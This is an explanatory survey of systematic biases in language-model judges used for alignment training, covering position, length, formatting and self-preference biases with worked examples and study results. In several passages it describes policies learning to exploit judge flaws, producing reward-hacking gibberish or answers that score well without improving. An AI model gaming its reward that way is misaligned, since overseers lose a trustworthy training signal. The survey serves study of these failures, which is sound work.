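# Systematic biases of language-model judges used in alignment training

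## How do language models grade other models during training?

A language-model judge is a language model that compares, scores or checks the answers of another model. Developers use judges to test finished models and to grade answers during alignment training, the late stage in which a model that has learned to predict text learns to behave as people want. Human raters once supplied most of the verdicts at this stage, but models now supply many of them, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and a model's label costs less than a cent.

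Many language-model judges favour the answer that comes first, the longer answer, or their own answer, even where a careful reader would see no difference in quality. Such a bias distorts rankings when the judge is used in a test, but its effect lasts longer in training because the model's behaviour shifts towards what the judge favours.

### One prompt, from answer to training signal

A model in training, which researchers call the policy, might be given the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" The policy assigns a probability to every possible answer, so sampling from it several times produces several answers. Suppose answer A explains in two sentences that the starch in bread recrystallises as it cools, fastest just above freezing, and recommends keeping the loaf at room temperature or freezing it. Answer B attributes the staling to the fridge's dry air and adds a bulleted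 list of six storage tips. A judge reads both and prefers A. How this preference is used depends on the training method.

The simplest method discards all but the best answer. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes the steps: sample several answers, rank them, and fine-tune the model on the best one as if it were a reference answer. Other methods also train on the rejected answers.

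Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference data, in which each item contains a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. Training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. The judge affects training only through the label, which is the same whether an answer won because its chemistry was better or because it was shorter.

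A developer can also use preference data to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any individual answer a score. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win, while an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of winning. The developer fits the model by finding the scores that best reproduce the labels. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce answers that score well, including many that no judge has compared.

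Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) can take its reward directly from a judge, without preference data. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this setup at Meta in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The model being trained wrote eight answers to each prompt, a judge scored each from 0 to 9, and training compared each score with the group's average. Suppose the eight answers score 8, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. An answer that scored 8 gets an "advantage" of (8 − 5)/2 = +1.5, and training makes it more likely. An answer that scored 3 gets −1 and becomes less likely.

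A uniformly generous judge does no harm here, because adding a point to all eight scores does not change any answer's advantage. But if the judge adds a point only to answers with bulleted lists, those answers score higher relative to the rest, and the policy moves towards lists.

Reinforcement learning has traditionally included a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength. Without it, a policy can degenerate into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025). Some recent recipes drop the penalty anyway. Liu and colleagues set β to zero because the penalty did not improve their results, and *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports better results without it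 once training has run for a while. Dropping the penalty may be sensible for performance, but then nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to the starting model if it begins to exploit a flaw in the judge.

### The same answer in three judging formats

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three ways of asking a judge for a verdict.

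In pairwise comparison, the judge reads A and B together and names the better one. For the bread question it replies "A", which is already a preference label. Because the order of the answers may affect the verdict, Pombal and colleagues run each comparison twice with the order swapped, and record a tie if the winner changes. In GRPO, comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgments, or 56 with both orders, while scoring each answer alone takes eight. Liu and colleagues worked mainly with single scores for this reason.

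With a direct score, the judge sees only answer A and gives it, say, 8 out of 9. There can be no order effect without a second answer, but nothing fixes what an 8 means, so one judge's 8 may be another's 6. Whole-number scores are also coarse. Liu and colleagues made theirs finer by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so a judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 returns a reward of 7.4.

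A rubric breaks the verdict into separate checks. For the bread question it might contain three criteria:

- names a change in the starch as the cause (weight 5)
- recommends a better place to keep the loaf (weight 3)
- explains why cold speeds up the change (weight 2)

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a judge that reads the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, and replies yes, partly or no. The reward is a weighted sum of these replies. For example, answer A receives yes, yes and no on three criteria, which gives it 8 points out of 10 and a reward of 0.8. Answer B gets the cause wrong, but receives 0.3 if one of its six tips is sound.

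Pombal and colleagues point out that this format removes both the order problem and the floating scale. The judge must still interpret each criterion. "Names a change in the starch" leaves little room for bias, whereas "communicates clearly" leaves plenty. A language model often writes the rubric as well, so its preferences can shape the criteria before the policy has answered anything. The rubric-writing instructions in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* aim to prevent one version of this problem by requesting criteria that a policy cannot satisfy with templates, keyword stuffing or excessive length.

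### From Constitutional AI to rubric rewards

The practice goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A model criticised and revised its own answers using written principles. A model then compared pairs of answers against those principles, and Anthropic trained a preference model on its choices. Human raters still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the method as a specialised form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback that is particularly effective for making models harmless.

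In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers. They found that it agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other, which did much to make model judges respectable. They also named three biases in model judges: position bias (favouring an answer because of where it appears), verbosity bias (favouring longer answers even when the length adds no quality) and self-enhancement bias, which most researchers now call self-preference. They knew about the problem when they wrote their judge prompt, which Lambert reprints, and in it they told the judge to disregard order and length.

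UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset released the same year, contains answers from a varied pool of models to about 64,000 prompts, with ratings by GPT-4. Few academic groups could have paid human raters to produce a dataset that large. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, its predecessor OLMo 2 and the related Tülu 3 both later used an UltraFeedback-style judge to build preference pairs.

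Rubric rewards followed in 2025. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model drafts criteria from a question and a reference answer and sorts them into essential, important, optional and "pitfall" items, the last of which cover common mistakes. The approach suits medical advice and open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer.

### What developers do now

The Olmo 3 report describes a current training pipeline in unusual detail, and in it judges supply only some of the preference labels and rewards. Training consists of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the reasoning model's DPO stage, the developers paired an answer from a strong model (Qwen3 32B) with one from a much weaker relative (Qwen3 0.6B) and marked the strong model's answer as preferred, without using a judge. Of the 200,000 prompts, 32,778 come from UltraFeedback, but the new labels don't use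 GPT-4's earlier ratings. The non-reasoning version combines both approaches. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs and another 125,000 labelled by a GPT judge. The reasoning model's reinforcement learning stage uses a variant of GRPO and combines automatic checks with judge rewards on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

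*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks without a checkable answer, the company replaced conventional reward models with rubric-guided data and a "generative reward model", a judge that reasons in text before it scores. The policy itself is the judge, so the same network writes the answers and grades them. Reinforcement learning improves both skills together, with only a small set of human annotations. The report calls the scoring "highly robust". That may be true, but a preference in the shared weights can now affect both the answer and its grade. DeepSeek then merges more than ten specialist models into one by training it to match their output probabilities, so any bias a specialist has picked up can pass into the released model.

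Closed laboratories publish less about their graders, though OpenAI is a partial exception. Liu and colleagues note that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI used reasoning models as judges for safety training in 2024.

### Why more labels do not cure a lean

Every judge makes mistakes, but training still works despite many of them if they are random. Suppose a judge picks the worse answer in a random 30% of pairs. Over 10,000 pairs, it still picks the better answer about 7,000 times, so the training signal is weaker than it should be but still favors the better answers.

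Suppose a judge compares 10,000 pairs of equally good answers, and one answer in each pair uses a bulleted list. If the judge has no bias for or against lists, the list wins between 4,900 and 5,100 times in 19 out of 20 repetitions of the exercise. The random errors nearly cancel, so the policy learns almost nothing about lists. If the judge has a steady 60/40 bias towards lists, the list wins about 6,000 times. A developer might attribute a 60/40 split to chance with only 100 pairs, but 10,000 pairs rule that out. The surplus of about 2,000 labels favouring lists pushes the policy towards using them.

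Lambert's rule of thumb is that preference data from models has less noise but more bias than data from humans. Human raters get tired, disagree and read carelessly, but their individual tastes differ and partly cancel out. They still share some tastes, such as a liking for longer answers. A single model with a single prompt may label the entire set, and because it gives much the same verdict each time, its preferences affect every label. Xia and colleagues define the judge's error relative to human preference. If half of human raters would choose a response formatted as a list and the judge chooses it 60% of the time, the bias is ten percentage points.

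Xia and colleagues warn that adding some human labels to a judge's labels does not generally correct the judge's bias. For example, if a judge prefers the answer with a list in 60% of 10,000 comparisons, adding 500 evenly split human labels lowers the list's share of wins only to 59.5%. Using several judges can reduce noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several frontier models score each criterion and keeps the median, which dampens the noise from any one model. But if most of the models favor lists, the median score will too.

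A judge's biases can affect alignment training without anyone noticing, because the reward rises both when answers improve and when the policy learns to produce what the judge favors. Pombal and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which models that help train themselves can come to score better by their own preferences without improving at the task. Testing the finished model with a second judge may not expose the problem, because that judge may have the same biases. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 report scores 43.9 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, after fine-tuning, then 50.6 after DPO and 52.1 after reinforcement learning. Some of that gain surely comes from better answers. The benchmark's makers added a statistical correction for length once they knew that judges reward longer answers, but the score can't be corrected in this way for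 biases that nobody has identified yet.

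## Do the order, length and layout of answers sway the judge?

An answer's position doesn't affect its quality, so a judge whose verdict depends on order is making a mistake. Researchers can detect this bias from the judge's verdicts alone. Length and layout are harder to assess, because a longer answer may contain something the reader needs and a list may be easier to follow than a paragraph. Researchers therefore need some outside standard of quality before they can call a preference for long or tidy answers a bias.

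### The swap test

The usual test for position bias is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. If the judge picks the same answer both times, the order made no difference. If it picks whichever answer comes first, its verdict reverses when the order does.

Researchers usually report one of two numbers. The reversal rate, or flip rate, is the share of pairs on which the winner changes when the answers swap places. The first-place rate is how often the judge picks the answer shown first, counted over both orders, and it is 50% for a judge with no overall preference for either position. A judge that reverses on 20% of pairs still has a first-place rate of exactly 50% if it favours the first position in half of those pairs and the second position in the other half.

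A reversal doesn't prove that order mattered, because language models also change their verdicts at random. Suppose a judge ignores order but reads the content unreliably. Each time it sees a pair, it independently picks the answer it tends to prefer with probability p and the other answer with probability 1 − p. Its two verdicts disagree if it picks the preferred answer first and the other second, or the other way round. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so the chance of a reversal is 2p(1 − p). This is 18% when p is 0.9, 42% when p is 0.7 and 50% when p is 0.5.

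Independent noise about content can't produce a reversal rate above one half, because 2p(1 − p) equals ½ − 2(p − ½)², and the squared term is never negative. Mixing easy and hard pairs doesn't raise this limit, because an average of numbers that are all at most one half is also at most one half. So if a judge reverses on more than half of its pairs, independent noise about content cannot be the whole explanation.

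Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, applied this bound to a panel of judges from four open-weight model families. The judges compared answers from the same four families in both orders, which gave 4,656 swapped pairs. Verdicts reversed in 55.4% of the pairs overall, with rates of 78.8% for the Gemma 2 judge, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5.

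If a judge ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q, its verdict reverses when the answers are swapped and it picks the same position both times. This happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's 78.8% reversal rate corresponds to such a judge picking the first answer about 88% of the time, and Yi's rate corresponds to one picking it about 63% of the time.

The reversals by Llama and Qwen are unlikely to be noise, although noise alone could produce reversal rates like theirs, which are under the 50% bound. Random reversals would favor the first and second answers equally, so the panel would pick the first answer about 50% of the time. It did so 77.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected if every reversal favored the first answer (50 + 55.4/2 = 77.7%). Ties make this calculation slightly inexact, but nearly all the reversals must have favored the first answer,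 including those by Llama and Qwen.

### Why one study finds 55% and another 4%

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Soumik tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, found a position bias of at most 0.04 for all five, and called it negligible. This bias score is the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, so 0.04 could mean 52% against 48%.

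Part of the gap comes from the models, since the judges in the four-family panel are older and Awuni and colleagues ran them in compressed form. But the differences between the tests probably matter at least as much. In Soumik's position test, the judge sees two identical answers and can reply "tie", which is an easy case. A judge can recognise two copies of the same text and still be swayed by order when it has to choose between different answers of similar quality. The panel's judges always compared different answers and declared a tie only 3.4% of the time. Many of those choices were hard, since two human annotators who labelled 400 of the pairs agreed on only 66.5% of them.

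Soumik's results on real answers support this reading. In one condition, each judge compared 400 pairs from the MT-Bench benchmark in both orders, and Soumik recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. Ties rose from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o, from 4% to 17% for Llama and from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So roughly one in six of GPT-4o's verdicts changed when the order was reversed, even though GPT-4o had passed the test with identical answers.

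Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how often 21 judges chose the answer shown first on MT-Bench. The rates differed from 50% by as little as 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and as much as 19.2 (Qwen 3 8B). Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points, while Soumik's result for the same model amounts to at most 2 points on this scale. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points and GPT-4o by 4.5, although Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4, which may have made them look worse than they are in normal use.

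The bias tends to be stronger on harder questions. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues ran on both benchmarks, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench.

Checking that a judge gives the same verdicts when rerun does not rule out position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer would have a perfect test-retest reliability of 1. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, and its reliability of 0.992 was among the highest.

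Some published figures for position bias are also too high because researchers read the verdict from the probabilities the judge assigns to its first token, which takes less compute than letting it write a reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a verdict from the first token on those pairs selected whichever answer was shown first. This shortcut shifted the measured position bias by 42 points, but it changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

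Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) give the clearest comparison between generations of judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They sent each judge 439 pairs of answers, twice in the original order and once with the answers swapped. To isolate the effect of order, they subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed on repetition from the rate at which they changed after the swap. By this measure, the swap changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's. It changed no more than 6% for any of the five judges from 2026, which include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

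So position bias has largely disappeared from current general-purpose judges, at least on pairs like these. It persists in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed reply instead of writing text. Developers may find these models attractive because the median language-model judge costs 37 times as much. Lukassen and colleagues found position bias in all eight they tested. Jev, one of the steadier ones, changed 8 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, and Tev1 changed 24, even though every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

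Some judges favour the second answer rather than the first. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, and found that order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. In 794 of these, the judge picked whichever summary came second, both before and after the order was swapped. In only one case, it picked whichever came first both times. GPT-4o-mini also tended to favour the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral.

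### What position bias does to preference labels

Suppose a judge goes by content in half of all pairs, picking the better answer 80% of the time, and picks whichever answer comes first in the other half. If the pipeline shuffles the order, the first answer is the better one half the time, so the judge is right in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% of pairs.

When the order of answers is shuffled, position bias acts like random error and mainly increases the number of labels needed. That number is inversely proportional to the square of the judge's margin over chance. The margin has fallen from 30 percentage points to 15, so the developer needs about four times as many labels to establish the same preference.

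A fixed order is much worse. Suppose a script always places the new model's answer before the old model's. If the two models are equally good, the new one wins all the pairs in which the judge follows position and half of the rest, or 75% in total. If the new model's answer is worse in every pair, it still wins 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%, so most of the labels are wrong. A policy trained on them learns to imitate the new model, including its habits.

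Answers can easily end up in a fixed order by accident, because preference datasets often store the chosen answer before the rejected one. Lukassen and colleagues found that CALM, a benchmark for judge biases, always shows the better answer first. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first would look accurate on it, so they shuffled the order before running their own tests.

Judging every pair in both orders reveals which verdicts reverse, but a developer must then decide how to treat them. Awuni and colleagues count them as ties, which cancels the position bias but also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. With a judge like their Gemma, a developer would lose nearly four-fifths of the data. The lost pairs are also unlikely to be a random sample, because the pairs that keep the same verdict when swapped are mostly the easy ones. Across most of the cues that Lukassen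 and colleagues tried on typed decision models, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

If training uses the judge's probability as a reward, the order of the answers can matter even when the verdict stays the same. In the position test, the typical typed decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts, and a flip rate does not count these changes.

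### Does the judge like longer answers, or better ones?

Scoring answers one at a time removes the effect of their order, but the judge can still favour longer answers. In GRPO, any bonus it gives for length becomes part of the reward.

An obvious test for verbosity bias is whether longer answers win more often. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict and found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that verbosity matters much less than it did in 2023, but warn that they used only one comparison prompt and one measure of length. Length and quality are also confounded in ordinary data, so if the longer answers in a dataset happen to be slightly worse, a judge biased toward length could still produce a correlation of zero.

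Controlled tests can separate the effect of length from that of quality. Soumik took short answers to 50 questions and had a model elaborate on them without adding facts, which lengthened them from about 64 words to 178 on average. Since the added text is only filler, a fair judge should call a tie or prefer the shorter version. For another 25 questions, Soumik started with a full answer of about 485 words and cut it to roughly 40% of its length, so that the longer version was more complete.

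The table shows Soumik's results with a plain judging prompt and the results of a layout test described below. The scores for length and layout run from −1 to +1, where 0 means no preference.

| Judge | Preference for the padded version | Chose complete over truncated | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
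| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

The truncation results alone tell us little, because a judge that scored answers only by length would pass that test perfectly. When answers were padded without adding anything, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer version, while GPT-4o and Claude did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a strong preference here even though its correlation in Norman and colleagues' data was 0.0025, so a near-zero correlation does not rule out a bias towards length.

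With only 50 pairs, small scores could easily be due to chance. Claude's −0.12, for example, is a surplus of six wins for the shorter versions. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the surpluses of 20 and 22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama. The prompt also affects the score. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's score went from −0.04 to +0.26, so it was roughly neutral about length only without that instruction.

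More recent judges may have the opposite bias. Lukassen and colleagues used 500 pairs of correct answers in which one answer was clearer than the other, and added padding to one side at a time. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to reward the padding. All five judges from 2026 penalized it, so heavily that padding the clearer answer often made it lose.

Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias, and their prompt did tell the judges to ignore length. I would hesitate to call it one in every case, because padding can make a clear answer less clear. Still, their result reveals a gap in earlier tests. A judge that penalizes length fails only when the better answer is the long one, but CALM pads only the worse answer, so such a judge looks robust or even unusually accurate there.

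### Lists, headings and bold type

Layout had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. Soumik showed them the same content in markdown, with headings, bullets and bold type, and in plain prose, presenting each pair in both orders. The preference for markdown ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ties aside, a score of +0.76 means the markdown version won 88% of the time.

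The preference for markdown depends heavily on the subject. On mathematics and reasoning questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Gemini's score dropped to +0.25 and Claude's to zero, while GPT-4o preferred prose with a score of −0.45. Some of this preference may be sensible, because headings and bullets help readers follow a worked solution more than they help readers follow a short story.

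To find out how much, Soumik and another person chose between the versions for 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, Llama 73%, Claude 83%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%. The sample is tiny, and the two people agreed on barely more than half of the pairs. But even with a generous margin of error, the human rate is no higher than about 70%, well below the rates for the Gemini models.

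In *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, researchers collected cases where human raters and model judges disagreed and looked for features that might explain the disagreement, rather than starting with a list of suspected biases. They then took cases where humans and judges agreed, edited the answers to add a feature and counted how often the judge changed its verdict.

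According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the search drew on 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list had the strongest effect, reversing 28.6% of verdicts on average. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. The average over the five features is about 16%. GPT-4o was more easily swayed than the average judge, reversing its verdict on 39.4% of the list rewrites and, in a separate test, on 36.6% of changes in length.

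GPT-4o's 39.4% seems to conflict with its near-neutral score in Soumik's test. The edits may explain the difference. Soumik's pairs were meant to change only the formatting, whereas turning an answer into a *comprehensive* list may also make it look more thorough. We also can't tell from a reversal whether human readers would have changed their minds after the same edit.

### When length and structure are part of quality

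In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed the same edited answers to models and people to study length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They tested four reward models and three language-model judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In most rewriting tests, a language model that turns a paragraph into a list may also fix an awkward sentence or change the tone, and the judge could be reacting to those changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it, and had the judge compare the two versions. Both had passed through the rewriting model, so its side effects should be similar in each. For each feature, three people then compared each of 100 such pairs, and the majority's choice counted as the human verdict.

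The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose version 60.1% of the time. These rates alone don't show how far the models differ from people, who also liked the structured versions. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the structure pairs, the lowest figure for any feature, but on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon. The language-model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

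Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a strong reward model's verdicts and at −0.12 with those of the human raters, who slightly preferred answers without these features.

Structure does sometimes make an answer better, so several popular measures are not enough to show bias. A high win rate for lists, or a high reversal rate after an edit, is inconclusive because people might make the same choices. Agreement between judges from different companies is also inconclusive, because the judges may share a preference. *WHO PREFERS STRUCTURED REASONING?*, for example, compared language-model judges with human experts on document analysis in machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. Judges based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all rated analyses with a structured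 reasoning process above a simpler baseline, by between 7.6% and 32.0%. Four domain experts, who did not know which analysis was which, were split.

Two designs are better at separating bias from real differences in quality. The first controls the quality of the answers, as Soumik does by padding and truncating them. A judge that prefers the complete answer to the truncated one, and the padded answer to the original, is responding to length itself. This works only if the padding adds nothing useful, which is uncertain in Soumik's case because a model wrote it. The second design compares judge and human verdicts on the same edited pair. Any real gain in readability should affect both verdicts, so only the difference between them counts as bias. With either design, it helps to edit the better answer as well as the worse one, as Lukassen and colleagues did with padding.

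Human verdicts are an imperfect standard, because layout sways people too. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the human preference data behind their reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. Some of the lists they chose were probably better answers, while others probably just looked better to someone in a hurry, and a reward model trained on the labels cannot distinguish the two cases.

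## Do judges favour their own answers?

Researchers can test for position bias by swapping the order of two answers, and for verbosity bias by padding one of them. Self-preference is harder to test, because nobody can change who wrote an answer while leaving its text alone. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers over another model's is not enough to show bias, because a strong model's answers may be better.

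In a hypothetical example, three judges each compare their own answers with another model's on 100 prompts, and we know which answer is better in every pair.

| Judge | Pairs in which its own answer is better | Pairs in which it picks its own answer | Raw lead over an even split | Excess over true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and fair | 80 | 80 | +30 | 0 |
| Average and biased | 50 | 65 | +15 | +15 |
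| Weak and more biased | 25 | 45 | −5 | +20 |

Ranking the three judges by raw lead reverses their true order of bias, so the fair judge looks the most biased.

Raw score gaps between real models are just as hard to interpret. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher on average than other models' answers, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. GPT-5.5 may favour itself, or it may write better answers than Grok does. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference in this experiment disappeared once the comparison controlled for such confounds.

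### Adding an outside estimate of quality

The most direct remedy is to find out how often the judge's answer deserved to win. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond the Surface*, 2025) estimated this with "gold judgments", the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score is the rate at which the judge picks its own answers minus the rate at which the gold judgments pick them. It corresponds to the last column of the table above.

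Qwen2.5 72B, for example, slightly underrated its own answers relative to those of Llama 3.1 70B. It preferred its own in 52.3% of pairs, against a gold figure of 54.5%, which gives a DBG score of −2.2 points. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same pairs, so comparing the two judges without the gold figure would wrongly suggest that Qwen mildly favoured itself.

The same favouritism gives a smaller DBG score when one answer is much better than the other, which affects comparisons between judges. If δ is the true quality gap between the two answers and b is the bonus a judge gives its own, the score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the curve that a standard reward model uses to turn score gaps into chances of winning. A bonus of 0.5 lifts the win rate from 50% to 62% when the answers are evenly matched (δ = 0), but only from 95% to 97% when the judge's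 answer is far better (δ = 3).

The gold judges are also language models and have their own biases. On 100 pairs, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. The disagreements largely cancelled out, leaving similar overall win rates of 66% and 63%.

Human ratings are a more independent standard, but a person's 4 out of 5 may not mean the same as a judge's. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by fitting a regression, which in simplified form is:

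judge's score = baseline + slope × human score + γ (only if the judge wrote the answer)

The baseline measures a judge's general leniency, the slope measures how closely its scores follow human ratings, and γ measures its self-preference. With a baseline of 0, a slope of 0.8 and a γ of 0.25, an answer that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. The full version adds terms for models related to the judge and for the quality being rated, such as completeness or faithfulness.

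Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged the answers, and three trained people also rated each one. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive γ. Two older Claude models had a γ near zero, and Llama 3 8B had a negative one, mainly because it underrated the faithfulness of its own answers. The effects were small, around 0.02, when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the same size, so a bias this small could change which one ranked higher.

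Controlling for length barely changed these estimates. However, the regression assumes that judges and people share all other preferences. If a judge favours lists more than people do and also writes many lists, γ includes the effect of that preference. The preference gives the judge's own answers an undeserved advantage, but it would also give one to any other model's lists.

### Holding quality fixed

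Researchers can test judges on answers that are about equally good, instead of estimating how much better one answer is. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 prompts from 20 models and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the model chose its own answer both times.

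Even a fair judge would choose its own answer in both orders in fewer than half of these comparisons, because some verdicts reverse when the answers are swapped. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline. They take equally good answers from two other models, designate one in advance, and record how often the judge picks it in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of its comparisons and the designated answer in 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually preferred the other model's answer, choosing its own in 19.3% of comparisons and the designated answer in 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

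Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to zero. A score near zero does not always mean that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001 because it hardly ever picked the same answer in both orders. Even on pairs with a large gap in quality, it picked the better answer only 51% of the time. Of the 13 models that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time on such pairs, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

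The baseline does not seem to remove general tastes for a style or length, though Yang and colleagues say it does. The designated answer is arbitrary, so it should win about half of the pairs on which the judge gives a stable verdict, whatever the judge's tastes are. LongCat's baseline of 43.4% means only that its verdict stayed the same on about 87% of the baseline pairs when the answers were swapped. A judge that likes lists and writes lists would still appear to favour itself. The results also depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro being right about which answers are equal. If they overrate Claude's answers, Claude would appear biased against itself even if it judged accurately.

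Another way to hold quality fixed is to have different judges rank the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave eight models 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. The bias is the average rank the seven other judges give an answer, minus the rank its own model gives it. If the others place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is +2.

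| Judge | Places gained from own model | Rival answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 18.8% |

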